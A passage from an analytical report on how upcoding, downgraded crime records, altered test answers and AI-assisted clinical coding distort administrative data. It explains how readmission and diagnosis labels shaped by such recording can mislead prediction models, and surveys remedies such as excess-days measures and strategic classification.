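Insurers also search for diagnoses themselves. In a chart review, their staff reread a member's medical records for conditions that the doctor's bill left out. Insurers identified 33.2 million conditions this way in 2022, of which 9.0 million appeared in no other record of care that year. They also use health risk assessments, questionnaires and examinations often done during a home visit. MedPAC attributes about half of the coding gap in 2023 to these two methods, at a cost of $34 billion.

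Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews to find missing diagnoses but not to remove wrong ones. Such a search biases the record even if every diagnosis it adds is correct, because the old wrong ones remain.

### Crimes recorded as something less serious

A police officer called to a fight has to decide whether a crime took place and which one. The officer may record the same injury as a serious or minor assault, much as a hospital may record the same night as an admission or an observation stay. Police usually gain no money from the choice, but commanders' careers can depend on the crime figures.

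*LAPD misclassified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offenses* (2014), a Los Angeles Times investigation, examined a year of the city's crime records. The misclassified cases included hundreds of stabbings, beatings and robberies. If the police had classified them correctly, the official number of serious assaults would have been almost 14% higher. The department blamed mistakes, while some officers described pressure to meet targets for reducing crime.

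In England and Wales, a large household survey asks people whether they have been victims of crime, which gives a measure independent of police records. The Office for National Statistics compared the two in 2013. Between 2006/07 and 2011/12, crime recorded by the police fell by 33%, while the same kinds of crime fell by 17% in the survey. If the survey is right, the share of crimes that the police recorded fell by about a fifth over the period. Regular outside audits of crime recording had ended in 2007, as the gap began to open.

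In late 2013, a serving London officer told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were downgrading offences or failing to record them. In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" designation, which certifies quality, from police recorded crime figures, though they remained official statistics.

Later that year the police inspectorate published *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, which compared a sample of reports from the public with what each force had recorded. It estimated that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. The inspectors blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules as well as pressure from targets, so the 19% cannot all be attributed to gaming.

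In the 2010s some American police departments used records like these in predictive policing, in which software ranks places or people by expected crime. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed such systems while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. In nine, they found that records from the period of misconduct could have entered the system. They based this on overlapping dates and data sources, and did not measure how much the predictions changed. Los Angeles stopped using its best-known system, PredPol, in 2020.

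### Altered answers in Chicago

A multiple-choice answer leaves no room for judgement, so a false one has to be fabricated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers or administrators who had fabricated answers in Chicago's elementary schools between 1993 and 2000. From 1996, low scores could put a school on probation and make a pupil repeat a year.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, which would happen if the pupils had not learned what their answers suggested. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Honest classes can show either sign by chance, but if 5% of them showed each sign and the two were unrelated, only one in 400 would show both. Far more classes than that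 showed both, and Jacob and Levitt used the excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in low-achieving classrooms after the stakes rose.

The school district then allowed a direct test, which Jacob and Levitt describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003). In 2002, officials with no stake in the results retested about 120 classes a few weeks after the original exam. Classes that the method had flagged lost more than a year's progress on average. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns lost little, which suggests that their teachers had taught them well.

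The altered answers were concentrated in classes with unusually large gains, so a dataset of Chicago's most improved classrooms would have contained a much higher share of altered tests than the district as a whole.

### Software that helps write the record

AI scribes now draft medical notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and coding tools suggest diagnoses and billing codes from those notes. Vendors first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time. According to *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a policy brief from December 2025, the business case increasingly rests on revenue from more intensive coding.

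Such a tool can change the record a lot without adding anything false. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared the codes two teams gave the same 110 visits. The teams agreed on 73% of codes. After professional auditors removed every code that the note did not justify, agreement rose only to 77%, so most of the disagreement was between defensible choices. For one patient, one team listed quadriplegia and the other left it out.

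Shing and colleagues also gave a language model written instructions on how many conditions to code, ranging from only the main complaint to every problem in the record. At one set of hospitals, the model's codes scored 51 out of 100 for overlap with the existing record under the narrowest instructions and 14 under the broadest. A hospital using such a tool could change how it codes all its patients by editing a few paragraphs of instructions.

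The billing level of an office visit also depends on judgement. It reflects the problems treated, the data reviewed and the risk to the patient, and a chronic illness counts for more if the doctor calls it worsening rather than stable. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an in-house expert at the software company Oracle recoded 117 visits and disagreed with the hospital's professional coder on 56% of them.

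The most careful estimate of how AI scribes affect billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not reject more of their claims.

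Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week. If a visit is worth about two RVUs, the extra visits account for 1.6 of the 1.81 RVUs, so most of the extra revenue came from seeing more people. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe. The study did not establish whether the small rise per visit came from more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found a much larger effect at a network of six hospitals that gave doctors access to a scribe at different times. Output per doctor rose by about 20%. Each doctor saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels. They conclude that the shift towards complex visits reflects care that doctors delivered, because a scribe captures each visit more completely. But fuller notes can also support a higher code for the same care,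 so more complete notes don't establish that the higher codes reflect the care delivered.

The counts show little sign of a shift in either direction. Three high-level visits out of five or six additional ones is roughly the usual proportion at large American health systems. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that in 2024 the two highest levels made up 53% to 73% of established patients' visits at six systems that had adopted scribes.

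Trilliant Health found that this share had risen by 7 to 12 percentage points since 2018, and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. These figures are weak evidence about AI because the analysis has no comparison group, most of the period came before AI scribes were common, and new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose the coding level. Trilliant's earlier research had also found coding levels rising in doctors' offices generally.

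Insurers and hospitals have opposing financial interests in the question. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents insurers, estimated in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that about a fifth of the rise came from coding. Its best evidence is that it found no matching rise in treatment at the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose fastest. This suggests that hospitals were recording milder cases, but the hospitals with the fastest rises were not necessarily the ones using AI. BCBSA says only that about $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a later BCBSA study put the added cost at $942 million through 2025.

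The American Hospital Association calls the claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population in its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026). Billing companies blame the payment system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The effect probably also varies between hospitals. One health system gained $1,004 a month per provider (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*), about four times the San Francisco figure.

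An auditor could settle many of these disputes by comparing the code with a recording of the visit. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in July 2026 that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied deletes them after 30 days. Without a recording or transcript, the doctor is the main check on the AI's draft. Doctors in that network accepted 80% to 90% of the AI's text without changes, and accepted more as they gained experience.

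### What made the distortion larger or smaller

How far a record drifts depends on more than the financial incentive. All private Medicare insurers face the same formula, yet MedPAC found that coding among the ten largest in 2024 ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. How diagnoses are found also seems to matter. MedPAC cites a study of primary care doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which share in the insurer's revenue. Within two years, their private-plan patients' risk scores rose by 25%, although the patients used no more care and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise.

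How predictably a single entry affects an institution's income also matters. An insurer can look up how much a diagnosis of vascular disease will add to next year's payment, but a hospital doctor who orders observation cannot know whether that one stay will change the hospital's readmission penalty. This may be why upcoding by insurers is easier to detect than any effect of the penalty on the use of observation.

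People with enough discretion may alter a record even when they gain nothing. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined New York's high-school exit exams, which teachers marked at their own schools. Teachers had raised about 40% of the scores that fell just short of a pass. They did so before schools were judged on the results, apparently to help their pupils. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, so the graduation record changed too. The practice stopped after the state banned re-marking near misses and the city moved marking out of pupils' own schools.

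Outside checks seem to have helped with crime records as well. After the 2014 inspection in England and Wales, inspectors returned to individual forces. By the early 2020s, they estimated that police were recording more than 90% of reported crimes, up from 81%.

Changing the payment formula can save money without correcting the recorded diagnoses. CMS has phased in a new risk model that drops or limits the diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. Using diagnoses from the same period for both models, MedPAC calculated that the 2024 coding gap was about 18% under the old model and 9% under the new one. The additional codes that no longer affect payment are still in the data, so a developer who uses that data to train an AI model will still be training on them.

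## What does a model learn from such labels, and why can testing miss it?

A model trained on readmission records learns to predict what the hospital will record, which can differ from what happens to the patient. If unrecorded returns to hospital are spread evenly across patients, the model still ranks patients correctly. If they are concentrated in some groups, the model directs help to the wrong people, and a test on the same records can miss the error.

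### When some returns go unrecorded

The link between the true outcome and the label is

chance of a recorded readmission = chance of a true return × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the chance that the hospital records a return as something else, such as an observation stay. The equation assumes that hospitals do not record readmissions that never happened. Diagnoses from private insurers can err in that direction, so they would need an extra term for false entries.

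If *r* is 10% for everyone, a true risk of 30% appears as 27% and a true risk of 20% as 18%. The model underestimates every risk by a tenth but ranks patients correctly, so a hospital that uses it to decide which high-risk patients to phone after discharge would still phone the right ones.

Now suppose that *r* differs between two groups of 1,000 patients who are equally likely to return.

| | Group A | Group B |
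|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| *r* | 5% | 30% |
| Recorded readmissions | 190 | 140 |
| Best prediction from the records | 19% | 14% |

If the nurses have time to phone 1,000 people, all the calls go to group A. The model would rank group B above group A only if group B's true rate exceeded 27%.

The model can use anything that predicts how staff will classify a stay, such as the hospital or the hour of arrival, even if no column names the group. Data on what staff do can be very informative. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative and care-team activity data from about 42.9 million hospitalisations. They performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record, despite having no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes.

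There is evidence that *r* varies between patients. *Evidence of Racial and Geographic Disparities* examined 3.6 million Medicare observation stays and short inpatient stays from 2007 to 2010. Within the same hospital, Black patients were 3.9 percentage points more likely than white patients to be under observation, and rural patients were 5.4 points less likely than urban ones. The study covered all such stays, not only returns after a discharge, so its figures are not estimates of *r*.

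The evidence for variation between hospitals is weaker. *Outcomes of Heart Failure Admissions Under Observation Versus Short Inpatient Stay* cites an analysis of the 10% of hospitals whose readmission rates fell most between 2011 and 2012. Their use of observation within 30 days of a first stay rose by an average of 25%. But hospitals selected for the largest falls tend to be ones that happened to use more observation that year, and Zuckerman's team found almost no correlation across hospitals in general. The uncounted share of returns grew over time, so *r* also varies by year.

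A well-known earlier case involved cost instead of billing status. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented racial bias in a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

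### Why the usual tests can miss the error

Developers normally set aside part of their data for testing. If the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, they are missing the same kinds of returns. In the example above, 19% of group A and 14% of group B have a recorded readmission in the test data. These are the rates the model predicts, so it appears perfectly calibrated.

This model would even score better on the test than one that gave everyone the correct risk of 20%. Its C statistic, which measures ranking, is 54.5%, while the correct model's is 50%, the same as guessing. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and label, is also slightly better (0.137 against 0.139, where lower is better). The 70 unrecorded returns are labelled 0 in the test data, so lower predictions for those patients get better scores.

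Tests that compare groups can catch some of this. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) cites Obermeyer's finding as a reason to check readmission models for fairness. The study used 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital and checked 16 subgroups by race, age, sex and insurance. All of them passed its thresholds, which limited the gaps in the C statistic and in the false negative rate (the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to flag).

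A false negative check would reveal the problem in the two-group example, because the model flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The check still works when some labels are missing if the unrecorded returns resemble the recorded ones. But if hospitals mostly put milder cases under observation, and the model gives those patients lower scores, the check will understate how many returns the model misses.

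Another common measure, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, is more easily distorted. In Adisa's results it was between 28% and 30% for every racial group, which would look fair even if *r* differed between groups. If *r* were 5% in one group and 30% in another, a recorded share of 28.5% in both would mean that 30% of flagged patients in the first group had actually returned, and 41% in the second. Patients in the second group would have to be sicker before the model flagged them. Adisa used the recorded label for every test, so the results cannot rule this out.

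### Testing diagnoses against blood samples

To measure the damage directly, researchers need a true outcome from outside the institution's records. For diagnoses, *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses data from UK Biobank, a large British research study. UK Biobank took blood from its participants when they joined between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor thought they needed a test. The paper uses the 186,449 participants whose medical records were available from at least a year before they joined.

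Many people with blood values in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia had neither a diagnosis nor a relevant prescription already in their records. The share ranged from 19% of people with diabetes-range values to 62% of those with anaemia-range values.

The team then trained models for case finding, or choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. The models had the same inputs, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results. The team evaluated them on people who were not in the training data and had no recorded diagnosis. The table shows how many people with disease-range values each model would find per 1,000 tests if doctors tested the 10% with the highest scores.

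| Condition | No record of the condition | Found by random testing | Found by model trained on recorded diagnoses | Found by model trained on blood results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 7.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Kidney disease | 32% | 3.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Anaemia | 62% | 30 | 64.7 | 91.6 |

The models trained on recorded diagnoses were much better than random testing, but they found 23% to 29% fewer cases than the models trained on blood results. These figures come from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A simpler method, logistic regression, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney disease it showed no gap at first, because the model trained on blood results fitted poorly with hundreds of sparse diagnosis-code columns. Without those columns, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 17% fewer cases than the one trained on blood results.

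Jeong and colleagues also trained models to predict which people would receive a diagnosis in the next five years. Developers often test a model against such later diagnoses because they have no blood results. The table shows the C statistics of the anaemia models under both tests.

| Model trained on | Tested against blood results | Tested against diagnoses in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
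| Blood results | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| Blood results or recorded diagnoses | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Recorded diagnoses | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| Diagnoses in the next five years | 62.8% | 69.6% |

When the team tested the models against later diagnoses, the model that was best at detecting blood results in the anaemia range ranked last and the worst ranked first, so a developer who had only the medical records would have chosen the model that was worst at detecting those results.

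For diabetes, the model trained on later diagnoses found as many cases as the one trained on blood results. Doctors had recorded 81% of the missing diabetes cases within five years, compared with 31% of the missing anaemia cases. A later diagnosis is therefore a reasonable test when doctors record nearly every case quickly.

One blood test does not establish a disease, and some of the "missed" cases were temporary. The study retested 452 people with anaemia-range values who still had no diagnosis a few years later, and only 26% were still in that range. But borderline cases do not explain the gap between the models, because the model trained on recorded diagnoses still found 48% fewer cases when the team counted only people with more severe anaemia.

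The study shows selective recording but not gaming, since a doctor may reasonably decide that a slightly low value needs no diagnosis. But the chance of a diagnosis could be predicted from the patient's earlier records, so that chance works like an *r* that varies between patients. Among people whose blood tests were in the diabetes range, 20% of the tenth least likely to have a diagnosis had one, compared with 98% of the tenth most likely. Jeong and colleagues give an equation like the one above and point out that rankings can change when the chance of recording varies.

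The direction of the error is hard to predict. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white and poorer participants than in white and better-off ones at the same severity. For diabetes, the model trained on recorded diagnoses would have flagged 26% of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing, including 32% of those with blood values in the diabetic range. The model trained on blood results would have flagged 74%, including 89% of those with values in that range. Part of that difference may arise because the blood measure can be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level.

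### When the inputs drift too

Hospitals and insurers also record the diagnoses that models use as inputs. Suppose a hospital records kidney disease only in severely ill patients, and 40 of the 100 patients with the diagnosis return. A model learns to predict a 40% risk of return for patients with this diagnosis. The hospital then starts recording it in milder patients too, which adds 100 patients, 20 of whom return. The model predicts 80 returns among the 200 patients, but only 60 happen.

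If the hospital also records six of those 60 returns as observation stays, the developer sees 54 readmissions where the model predicted 80. A common remedy is to scale the predictions down to match the records, here by 32.5%. The correct reduction would be 25%, because the six patients recorded under observation did return. The developer cannot tell from these records alone how much of the gap comes from fewer patients returning than predicted and how much comes from the way the hospital recorded them.

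An earlier stay can be an input as well as a label. The strongest predictor in Adisa's models was the number of admissions in the previous 12 months. If a dataset counts only inpatient stays, patients at a hospital that uses more observation stays will appear to have fewer earlier stays and lower risk.

Rule changes can suddenly make a model's predictions worse. In October 2015, American hospitals and insurers switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which has about five times as many codes. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, used commercial insurance claims to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. They trained a model on data through 2013 and tested it month by month. Its C statistic fell gradually, then rapidly between October and December 2015.

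Lee and colleagues had translated the old codes into new ones with an official conversion table, but 27% of the old codes had no simple equivalent and 3% had none at all. Some diagnoses suddenly became about twice as common when the codes changed. The outcomes were also diagnosis codes, so the change affected both the inputs and the labels. They then gave more weight to earlier patients whose codes resembled the new ones, but this improved the predictions only slightly.

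*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls changes like these definition-level shifts, because the meaning of the data changes while their quality may not. COVID-19, for example, had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on pneumonia records from those months would have learned partly from COVID-19 cases.

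Some models are much more stable. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals for several years. The models' C statistics hardly changed. Calibration shifted for delirium at one hospital and for sepsis at both, but not for kidney injury.

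The team took the delirium and sepsis labels from discharge codes, and the kidney injury label from criteria based on laboratory values. They suggest that the codes were more vulnerable to changes in coding policy, but did not test this. Kidney injury was also much more common, but reducing the number of cases did not produce a shift. They found no loss of clinical usefulness in any of the models, so a change in calibration does not always lead to worse decisions.

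### Moving a model to another hospital

Readmission models can also perform worse even when the rules have not changed. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, tested three models from one American children's hospital, one each for children with a recent hospital stay, children without one, and young infants. They fitted the models to data from 2016 to 2018 and tested them on patients from 2019.

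At the original hospital, the C statistics fell from 76–84% to 65–73%. The higher figures came from the data used to fit the models, so part of the fall may be the usual drop in performance when a model is applied to new cases. At 47 other children's hospitals, the typical C statistics were similar to the original hospital's in 2019, but calibration was poor. The model for children with a recent stay was adequately calibrated at three of these hospitals, and each of the other two models at nine.

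Carroll and colleagues counted observation stays as readmissions, so switching patients between inpatient and observation status could not have changed their labels. This makes their results a useful comparison for anyone who suspects gaming. A model can fail at a new hospital because the patients or care there differ, even if both hospitals record returns in the same way.

*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) trained models on Taiwanese insurance records and tested them on American data. Predictions transferred well for heart attack, pancreatic cancer and several other diseases, but readmission and admission to intensive care appeared more sensitive to local patterns of care. The study did not isolate the cause. *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* found disappointing calibration when a Swiss hospital tested a model from Epic, an American health-records company.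 Among the possible reasons, the paper lists a difference in how the outcome was defined.

### What developers count as a readmission

*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, a 2018 study, adapted Medicare's definition of an unplanned readmission, noting that there was no standard one. *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* used a version of Medicare's rules that researchers had translated into Swiss medical codes. Other developers have written their own rules. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), which introduced a model called Comet, excluded readmissions in the first 24 hours because they may be transfers or clerical errors.

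*Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study in Taiwan, counted every recorded return to the same hospital. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Predicting 30‐Day Readmission in Advanced Heart Failure* also used phone calls to patients or their carers to ask about admissions elsewhere.

| Study | Returns that count | Returns that do not count |
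|---|---|---|
| *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* | Unplanned, same institution | Planned, or to another institution |
| *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* | Unplanned, under adapted Medicare rules | Planned |
| *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* | New inpatient stay | Within 24 hours of discharge |
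| Carroll and colleagues | Inpatient or observation, planned or unplanned, same hospital | To another hospital |
| Po and colleagues | Planned or unplanned, same hospital | To another hospital |
| *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Predicting 30‐Day Readmission in Advanced Heart Failure* | Unplanned, any hospital | Planned |

The available data often determine how a study defines readmission. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* and *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, a Chinese study, both counted all returns to the same hospital because their records did not reliably separate planned from unplanned ones. Some papers give few details about the label. *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* (Halac, Cocucci and Camerlingo, 2025) defined it as whether the patient was readmitted within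 30 days of discharge, but did not specify whether planned returns or returns to other hospitals counted.

The work in Taiwan shows how much the definition can affect the results. During revision, Po and colleagues found that their previously reported readmission rate of 9.7% covered only days 15 to 30. The rate for all 30 days was 20.8%. They rebuilt the label and repeated every later step of the analysis.

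Their corrected model had a C statistic of 81.6%, which is high for readmission. But much of this came from patients whose first stay the hospital had categorised as "planned admission or discharge", because 74% of them had a recorded return. When the team excluded these patients and retrained the model, the C statistic fell to 72.6%. The model had partly learned which patients were likely to have a return already scheduled, which is of little use to a nurse trying to prevent emergencies.

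In their main analysis, Po and colleagues gave the label 0 to the 128 people who died within 30 days of discharge without a recorded readmission. Leaving them out or counting death as a bad outcome hardly changed the results, but how deaths are labelled could matter more in a group with a higher death rate.

### If the aim is to predict the penalty

A hospital's finance department may want to forecast the fine, which Medicare calculates from recorded readmissions. For that purpose, the right predictions for groups A and B are 19% and 14%, rather than the true 20%. Adisa suggests that the Boston framework could be useful to hospitals subject to HRRP penalties.

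The objection is sound if the label matches the programme's count. Adisa describes the label as "consistent with CMS HRRP", but the data come from a single hospital. Medicare also counts returns to other hospitals. Even an exact copy of Medicare's label can be used to forecast the fine only while doctors and coders keep classifying stays the same way. The hospital would also need to forecast its expected readmissions and its peer group's median.

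A forecast of the fine becomes a problem when staff use it to decide who gets care. Adisa's proposed system would give staff a risk score for each flagged patient and suggest interventions, such as a medication review. Suppose a follow-up call prevents one return in ten. Phoning everyone in either group would prevent 20 returns, but the hospital would have recorded 19 of them as readmissions in group A and only 14 in group B. Patients in both groups would benefit equally, but phoning group A would reduce the hospital's penalty more.

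### When the model changes later labels

When staff act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes that developers use to train the next version. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to someone it expects to default, which makes default more likely.

A readmission model can prompt care that makes its own predictions wrong. Suppose that 40% of heart failure patients and 30% of pneumonia patients are readmitted, and that phone calls from nurses halve the risk, but the nurses can phone only one group. The first model ranks the heart failure patients higher, so the nurses phone them and their rate falls to 20%. A model retrained on the new records ranks the pneumonia patients higher, because their rate is still 30%. The nurses phone them instead, their rate falls to 15%, and the heart failure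 rate goes back up to 40%. The calls keep alternating between the groups with each retraining, even though every label is correct.

Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a repeated step:

next model = the model with the smallest error on the data that arise while the current model is in use

If retraining returns the same model, they call it performatively stable. They proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. The phone-call example breaks the second condition because a slight change in the scores can move all the calls from one group to the other.

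A stable model can still be wrong about what happens to patients. Suppose that 20% of patients return regardless of what the model predicts, but emergency staff see the score and choose observation more often when it is high. For simplicity, let *r* be twice the score. These numbers are invented, and the effect is possible, but researchers have not documented it.

| Model | Predicted risk | *r* while the model is in use | Recorded readmissions | True returns |
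|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| Second | 12% | 24% | 15.2% | 20% |
| Third | 15.2% | 30.4% | 13.9% | 20% |
| After many rounds | 14.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 20% |

With retraining, the prediction settles at 14.3%, where it matches the record exactly. The model is stable and looks well calibrated, but it misses more than a quarter of the returns. A developer who monitored only the recorded label would conclude that the early problems had been solved.

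Stability also does not guarantee the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. The forecast with the smallest error is more extreme than the stable one, because an extreme forecast pushes the coin towards one side and makes it easier to predict. A developer who minimises error alone may therefore favour a model that makes outcomes more predictable without improving them.

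Discharge decisions can create a similar loop. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) models a hospital that uses predicted readmission risk to decide when patients go home. A longer stay is assumed to lower the risk. If the predictions are biased, the hospital discharges some patients at the wrong time, and their outcomes become training data for the next model.

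Decisions can also determine which patients have a label at all. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that record outcomes only for people whom a decision-maker accepts, such as loan applicants who receive a loan. It shows that using only those outcomes can misdirect retraining and undermine the guarantee that it will converge. Medicare's readmission data have a similar gap, because they leave out patients whose first stay was under observation. If a hospital used a risk score to choose the status of that first stay, the score would help determine which patients the next model could learn from.

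## Can the distortion be measured and corrected?

A developer who suspects that readmission labels are wrong can count more kinds of return to hospital, identify the institutions most likely to have altered their records, or estimate how many entries are false. The most dependable method, and the most expensive, is to have someone with no stake in the records find out what happened to a sample of the patients.

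### Counting days instead of readmissions

The easiest correction is to redefine the outcome so that a hospital gains little by choosing one category over another. Ody's nine-code recount did something similar for diagnoses. CMS already publishes such an outcome, called excess days in acute care, for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of health-care quality, reviewed the heart failure version in 2021. According to its *Measure Worksheet*, one reason the developers gave for the measure was that reporting readmissions, observation stays and emergency visits separately encourages hospitals to game the results by moving patients between those categories.

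CMS adds up the time a patient spends in acute care over the 30 days after an inpatient stay, including all repeat visits. An emergency visit that ends with the patient going home counts as half a day. CMS converts hours under observation into half-days, rounding up, and counts each day of an unplanned readmission as a full day.

| Within 30 days of an inpatient stay | Readmission label | Days counted |
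|---|---|---|
| Unplanned readmission lasting four days | 1 | 4 |
| 20 hours under observation | 0 | 1 |
| Three emergency visits on different days, home each time | 0 | 1.5 |
| Admission for an operation planned in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Death at home on day 3 | 0 | 0 |

The woman with heart failure whose second stay could be inpatient or observation would add about a day to the count under either status. A developer with outpatient claims can build the same label for each patient, but many patients will have a count of zero, which calls for a different kind of model. CMS uses a two-part model that predicts whether a patient will have any days in acute care and, if so, how many.

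CMS compares each hospital's total with the total expected for similar patients. Among hospitals with at least 25 heart failure discharges between July 2016 and June 2019, the best tenth had at least 25 fewer days than expected per 100 discharges, and the worst tenth had at least 36 more.

CMS counts observation stays as returns but, unlike Sabbatini and colleagues, not as first stays, so the measure leaves out patients who were under observation the first time. The expected number of days still depends on recorded diagnoses, so coding drift can make a hospital look better than it is. A hospital can also record half a day instead of a four-day readmission by sending the patient home from the emergency department, even if the patient needed a bed. When a patient dies, CMS adjusts for the shorter time in which they could have returned, but it does not count the death against the hospital.

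The hospital-level results are also noisy. The developers split each hospital's patients at random into two groups and calculated the result for each. Agreement between the two results, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for hospitals with at least 25 discharges and 0.70 for those with at least 300. The model that predicts whether a patient has any days had a C statistic of only 59%.

To test validity, the developers compared the measure's results with hospitals' readmission rates and star ratings. One of NQF's reviewers objected that readmissions drive both sides of the comparison, so the test showed only that "the measure is correlated with itself". When the developers removed readmission results from the star ratings, the correlation with the ratings was weaker but remained.

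The excess-days measures have not yet been tested under the readmission penalty, which the HRRP still bases on readmission rates. They belong to a separate programme, in which hospitals lose part of their annual payment increase if they fail to submit data, but not if their results are poor. In July 2026 CMS extended the three existing measures to private-plan patients from fiscal 2028 and adopted a fourth, for diabetes, from fiscal 2029.

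CMS is also considering a version for outpatient procedures, which would cover some of the patients who have moved out of inpatient surgery. It would not cover a heart failure patient whose first stay was under observation. CMS's *Outpatient Excess Days in Acute Care (EDAC) Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meeting* (2026) describes a useful way to choose how long to follow patients. CMS's contractor compared patients' daily use of acute care after a procedure with their use in a randomly chosen earlier period. In hospital outpatient departments, the two rates met after 17 days for all procedures combined, but after two days for endoscopies. Later returns mostly reflect the patient's usual level of illness, so counting them adds noise to the label. The contractor also acknowledged that claims contain very little of the biological information, such as test results, that can affect how a hospital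 compares with others.

### Strategic classification

A wider definition helps only if the missing information appears elsewhere in the data. When an insurer's file contains a false diagnosis, no other entry shows that it is false. To find institutions that exaggerate, researchers have drawn on strategic classification, the study of how people change their data in response to a model.

Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces the field to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, which treated the problem as a game. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then chooses what to report by weighing the value of a more favourable decision against the burden of changing their data. The decision-maker must choose a rule that still works after everyone has responded to it.

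Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth $1,050 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $100 to obtain without making repayment any more likely, so an applicant will buy up to ten points to qualify. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, people who start with scores from 590 to 599 will buy enough points to reach it. If it sets the cutoff at 610, only people who start at 600 or above will qualify, as the bank wanted, but those who start between 600 and 609 will have to buy points to do so.

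The bank can do this only because it knows what a point costs. Most of the studies that Podimata surveys assume that such costs are known. The survey covers only changes to a model's inputs and leaves altered labels to a separate line of research.

### Which insurer exaggerates more?

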